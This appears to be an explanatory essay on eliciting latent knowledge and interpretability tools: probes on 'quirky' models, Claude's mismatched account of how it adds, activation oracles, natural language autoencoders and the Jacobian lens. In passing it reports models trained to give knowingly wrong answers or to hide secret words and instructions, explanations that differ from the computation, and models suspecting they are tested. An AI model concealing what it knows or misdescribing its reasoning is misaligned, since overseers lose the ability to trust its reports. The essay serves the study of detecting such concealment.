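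The most practical reply is to let a reporter say "unclear". The system can choose plans that plainly keep the diamond safe, so the vault's owner doesn't need a verdict on diamonds ground to dust. The mirror-image dog is still a problem, because recognising that a case is unclear may itself require knowing what people care about. But the argument mainly counts against guarantees that cover every possible case. It leaves room for a reporter that goes only somewhat beyond what people can check.

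### When a question matches nothing in the model

Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's world model. They define the honest answer as the variable's most probable value in that model. A variable missing from the model has no such value, so the definition doesn't cover this case.

An agent sometimes lacks a concept but has the information needed to work out the answer. Suppose Ana asks Ben for the total of his first two digits in number scrabble. Ben plays by lines and has never added the digits up, but he knows his cells and could work out the total from the magic square. It seems reasonable to call his answer honest, even though he derived it from his beliefs and didn't already believe it. The chair made of changing fields is a similar case. The definition of honesty could cover these cases if it included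 functions of the agent's variables, but it would have to include only the right ones, because the evaluator's opinion is also a function of those variables.

Other questions depend on a distinction that the model makes and people don't. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade in 1763, a century before anyone knew that jade was two minerals. The lump is jadeite, and the predictor forecasts that a process will turn it into nephrite. The owner asks whether the jade will still be there. "Yes" is correct in the owner's language, but it leaves out a change that the owner might care about a great deal.

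A more helpful reporter would answer "yes" and add that this leaves out something people have no concept for yet. To decide when to add this warning, it could check whether the answer would change under various ways people might later refine the concept. If "jade" came to mean only jadeite, the answer would become "no", so the reporter should warn the owner.

It would be worse for a reporter to adopt the refined concept without saying so. Suppose people who don't distinguish water from clear spirits keep a bottle of moonshine in a vault and call it a bottle of water. A thief swaps it for real water. A reporter using the refined concept would say that the vault contains a bottle of water. This would be true in the reporter's sense of "water", but the owners would take it to mean that their original bottle was still there.

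The further a model's concepts go beyond human ones, the more often its reporter will have to warn that an answer leaves something out. People would then have to either approve plans they can't fully assess or limit the system to plans they understand, and that limit would make the system much less useful.

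## Experiments in translating model states into human terms

Nobody has built the guarded vault, but researchers have built simple stand-ins by training models to give answers that the researchers know are wrong. They can then check whether they can still recover the right answer from the activations.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 412 + 325 = 737 and accepts 837. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".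 Training each of eight base models on each of twelve such tasks produced 96 quirky models.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the two differ. A probe can fit the training data by tracking either one, much as a direct translator and a human simulator both fit the easy cases in the vault.

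Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers set the floor, and a probe trained on the right answers in Alice prompts set the ceiling. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

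Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some probes on later layers followed the model's output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the trusted questions as at the best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob prompts.

These results show that a model can encode the right answer in a readable form while giving a different one. However, this is a very easy test for ontology mismatch. The questions concern sums, capital cities and whether a review is favourable, all of which are common concepts in the models' training text. The extra training also rewarded right answers in Alice prompts, so each model had just been trained on the distinction that the probe was meant to detect. Mallen and colleagues also point out that these models generally couldn't produce output that people would find hard to evaluate. A predictor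 that represents a vault in terms of fields would need a much more complicated probe, and nobody could label the hardest cases.

### How a model says it adds

A probe returns one number, which suits a yes-or-no question but gives little information about how a model reached its answer. An alternative is to ask the model. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, how it had added 36 and 59, and compared its explanation with what happened inside the model.

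Researchers traced two main paths through the network as it added two numbers. One estimated the size of the answer and arrived at something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer must end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

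The model probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add separately, by practicing predicting the right number. Its account is what a person would have written, so it reveals little about the computation. The account need not be a lie, since ordinary training doesn't require the parts of a network that produce explanations to have access to the parts that add. The model's procedure differs from the one it describes, but last digits and rough sizes are familiar concepts that people use to check their sums, so the example isn't evidence of alien concepts either. The traces also come from a simplified copy of the network that captures only part of what it does.

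### Activation oracles

If a model's explanations are unreliable, researchers can train a second model to describe the first one's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt that contains placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as whether the text is favourable. At each placeholder, after an early layer, they add a recorded activation *v* to the copy's own activation *h*, rescaled to the same length:

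*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|.

They then train the copy on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions that the original model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the copy to predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before or after the recorded activations. The correct answer always comes from the original text, so nobody has to know in advance what an activation means.

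A good test needs activations that contain something the text doesn't. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on 20 models of this kind. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. The oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets, so it had learned something fairly general.

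Other scores are harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. If researchers ask whether a model has recognised that a user is a doctor, the oracle might recover a phrase about a stethoscope and infer the answer even though the model never did, just as a powerful probe can do the computation itself. This is less of a problem for the Taboo test because the secret word isn't in the text.

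The wording of a question can also lead an oracle towards a particular answer. When Anthropic researchers trained oracles with a simpler method, rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about electronic locks, confidently made up a story about memorable brand names.

Even the best results concern concepts that people already have. The secrets were words like "moon" and "gold", so the test shows only whether an oracle can find a human concept that researchers put there, not how it would handle other kinds of concepts.

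### Reconstructing activations from text

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose the questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The "verbalizer" turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the "reconstructor" tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The score is

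1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

so it is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right.

Before the joint training, the two copies learn from summaries written by another model. The researchers asked that model to say what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This first stage brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

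A high score doesn't guarantee that the paragraphs correctly tell a reader what the activation represents in the model. If the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be the same, but every reader would be misled. The matrix *Q* similarly altered a small network's hidden layer without changing its output, because the next layer undid the change. Something similar happened in early experiments without the summaries, when some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up.

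Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the information depends little on exact wording or order. But the tests wouldn't detect descriptions that consistently swapped two meanings, such as "reward" and "penalty", because the French translation would preserve the swap.

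Editing the descriptions is a better check. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers took the verbalizer's description of the model's state, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it give odd numbers much more often. If the verbalizer had been using each word to mean the other, the edit should have pushed the model towards even numbers. This is good evidence that the words had their ordinary meanings, though the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model. A similar edit, which replaced a rabbit with a mouse, changed the rhyme in a poem about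 half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than statements about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

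Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check than claims about a text. The researchers wanted to know whether a model suspected it was being tested, which nobody can observe directly. When they made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often, or at least no more often. When they pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of a test, the mentions became more or less frequent, as expected. The descriptions therefore track something like suspicion, but the frequency of these mentions doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

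All these checks rely on people knowing roughly what effect a concept should have. If an activation encoded a distinction that people don't make, training would still reward the verbalizer for any text that helped the reconstructor. That text might be like a paint recipe, which lets a shop mix a colour exactly without telling anyone that a railway uses the colour to mark a closed line. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, which could be noise, unimportant detail or something important that the verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the last possibility, with the example of a model that can't describe the trigger for its own hidden behaviour.

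### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens needs no second model. It lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the calculation. A small change to an activation in one layer changes the last layer, both at that position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand texts to get a single matrix *J* for each layer. To interpret an activation *h*, they compute

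softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Averaging over many texts separates the words a state generally makes a model more likely to produce from the state's effect in one prompt. In a prompt that asks a yes-or-no question, almost any relevant state might make "yes" more likely, but that effect should mostly disappear in the average. When the researchers asked a model to count to five and introspect deeply, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

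Researchers test these translations mainly by changing the model's activations. They can swap the amounts of two words in an activation, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. When they suppress everything the lens picks up, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning, so these states do more than prepare the next word.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, calculating a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. The new version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But both versions turn any activation into a ranking of existing words, even when no word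 matches the state. The lens also doesn't capture most of a model's features. An outside reviewer, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, likewise treats the states that the lens picks out as an approximation to the model's real space of thought. Many of the features it misses are probably mundane, such as the length of a line of text, so difficulty putting a feature into words isn't a sign that the feature is alien.

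Developers are using these tools despite their faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used their autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve and test methods that examine activations directly. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

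### Distinctions with no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which it calls "xeno-representations". One hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly describes all four, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

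They support the possibility with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. They treat a network's internal state as a list of numbers that can take any value, so there are infinitely many states, and they count any set of states as a possible property. They then list every finite description in some language, shortest first, and pair each with a different state. Finally, they build a set that includes each paired state if its description leaves it out, and excludes it otherwise. This set disagrees with every description about at least one state, so nothing in that language describes it. There are therefore more possible properties than descriptions.

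This is sound mathematics, but it applies equally to points on a ruler. It shows that undescribed sets exist, not that a network has learned any of them, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that what a trained model represents is an empirical question. In fact, the argument can't apply to anything a network has learned, because they count computer code as a form of description, and a trained network is a finite file of numbers and a program that runs it. If one of the network's units responds to a certain set of states, the file, the program and the unit's position describe that set completely.

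Real networks also have only finitely many states, since computers store numbers with limited precision, but the number of possible properties is still enormous. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. A unit that responds when a weighted sum of those ten passes a threshold can pick out fewer than 10²⁴ of them. The total number of properties is therefore very weak evidence about the tiny part that training reaches. The important question is whether people can understand the distinctions in that part, and a description of billions of numbers doesn't help them do so.

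Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, about how researchers search. Probes require human labels, and researchers usually judge even label-free methods successful when people can name what the methods find. They would therefore be likely to find mostly familiar concepts, whatever else a model contains. Pierucci and colleagues still expect a large overlap with human concepts, because models learn mainly from human text.

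Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about what lies outside the labels. In an early image network, researchers could make sense of almost no units in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and reports that people can now understand most units in much larger models too. If so, some apparently alien units were products of poor designs and poor tools. But a sense of understanding isn't enough, since the people Colin and colleagues tested felt most confident about the features they located worst.

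To identify a real case, Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal structure that recurs across many contexts and changes the model's behaviour in a specific way when researchers alter it. Random changes of the same size should not have that effect, and researchers should test the structure on data they didn't use to find it. Attempts to interpret the structure should give weak or inconsistent answers even though the structure is stable.

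The last condition is the weakest, because researchers may simply have missed a good description. Othello-GPT's record of the board was stable and affected its moves, but "black" and "white" described it badly, and "mine" and "yours" later proved a better fit. People might also label a structure inconsistently because it mixes several ordinary features. A more demanding test would give people many examples of when the structure is active, let them practise, and measure how well they predict new cases. If a small network learned to do this from the same examples and people never did, that would be good evidence that the distinction is beyond human reach. If people did learn it, as grandmasters may have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, the distinction would be one that humans can grasp but had not yet named.

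### Coining new words

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should share new words for concepts that existing words don't capture. Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples pair requests that contain the word with responses that have the desired property. In their first experiments, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

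In later work with Oyvind Tafjord, they trained words for properties such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model what each word meant. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect, and many definitions did. People can use this method to ask a model about a concept they can illustrate with examples but can't yet define.

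So far, researchers have mostly chosen concepts that people already had words or phrases for, so the experiments show that a model can learn a new name for a human concept. To name a machine's concept, researchers would have to start with a structure found inside a model, and people would still have to learn what the name meant.

One result suggests how difficult this translation could be. Researchers trained a word that made a model answer in a single sentence, and the model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for a "lack" answer did make the model's answers much shorter, and it had a similar effect on a different model, Gemini. The synonym passed the test because it worked on models, but few people would guess that a "lack" answer is a short one.
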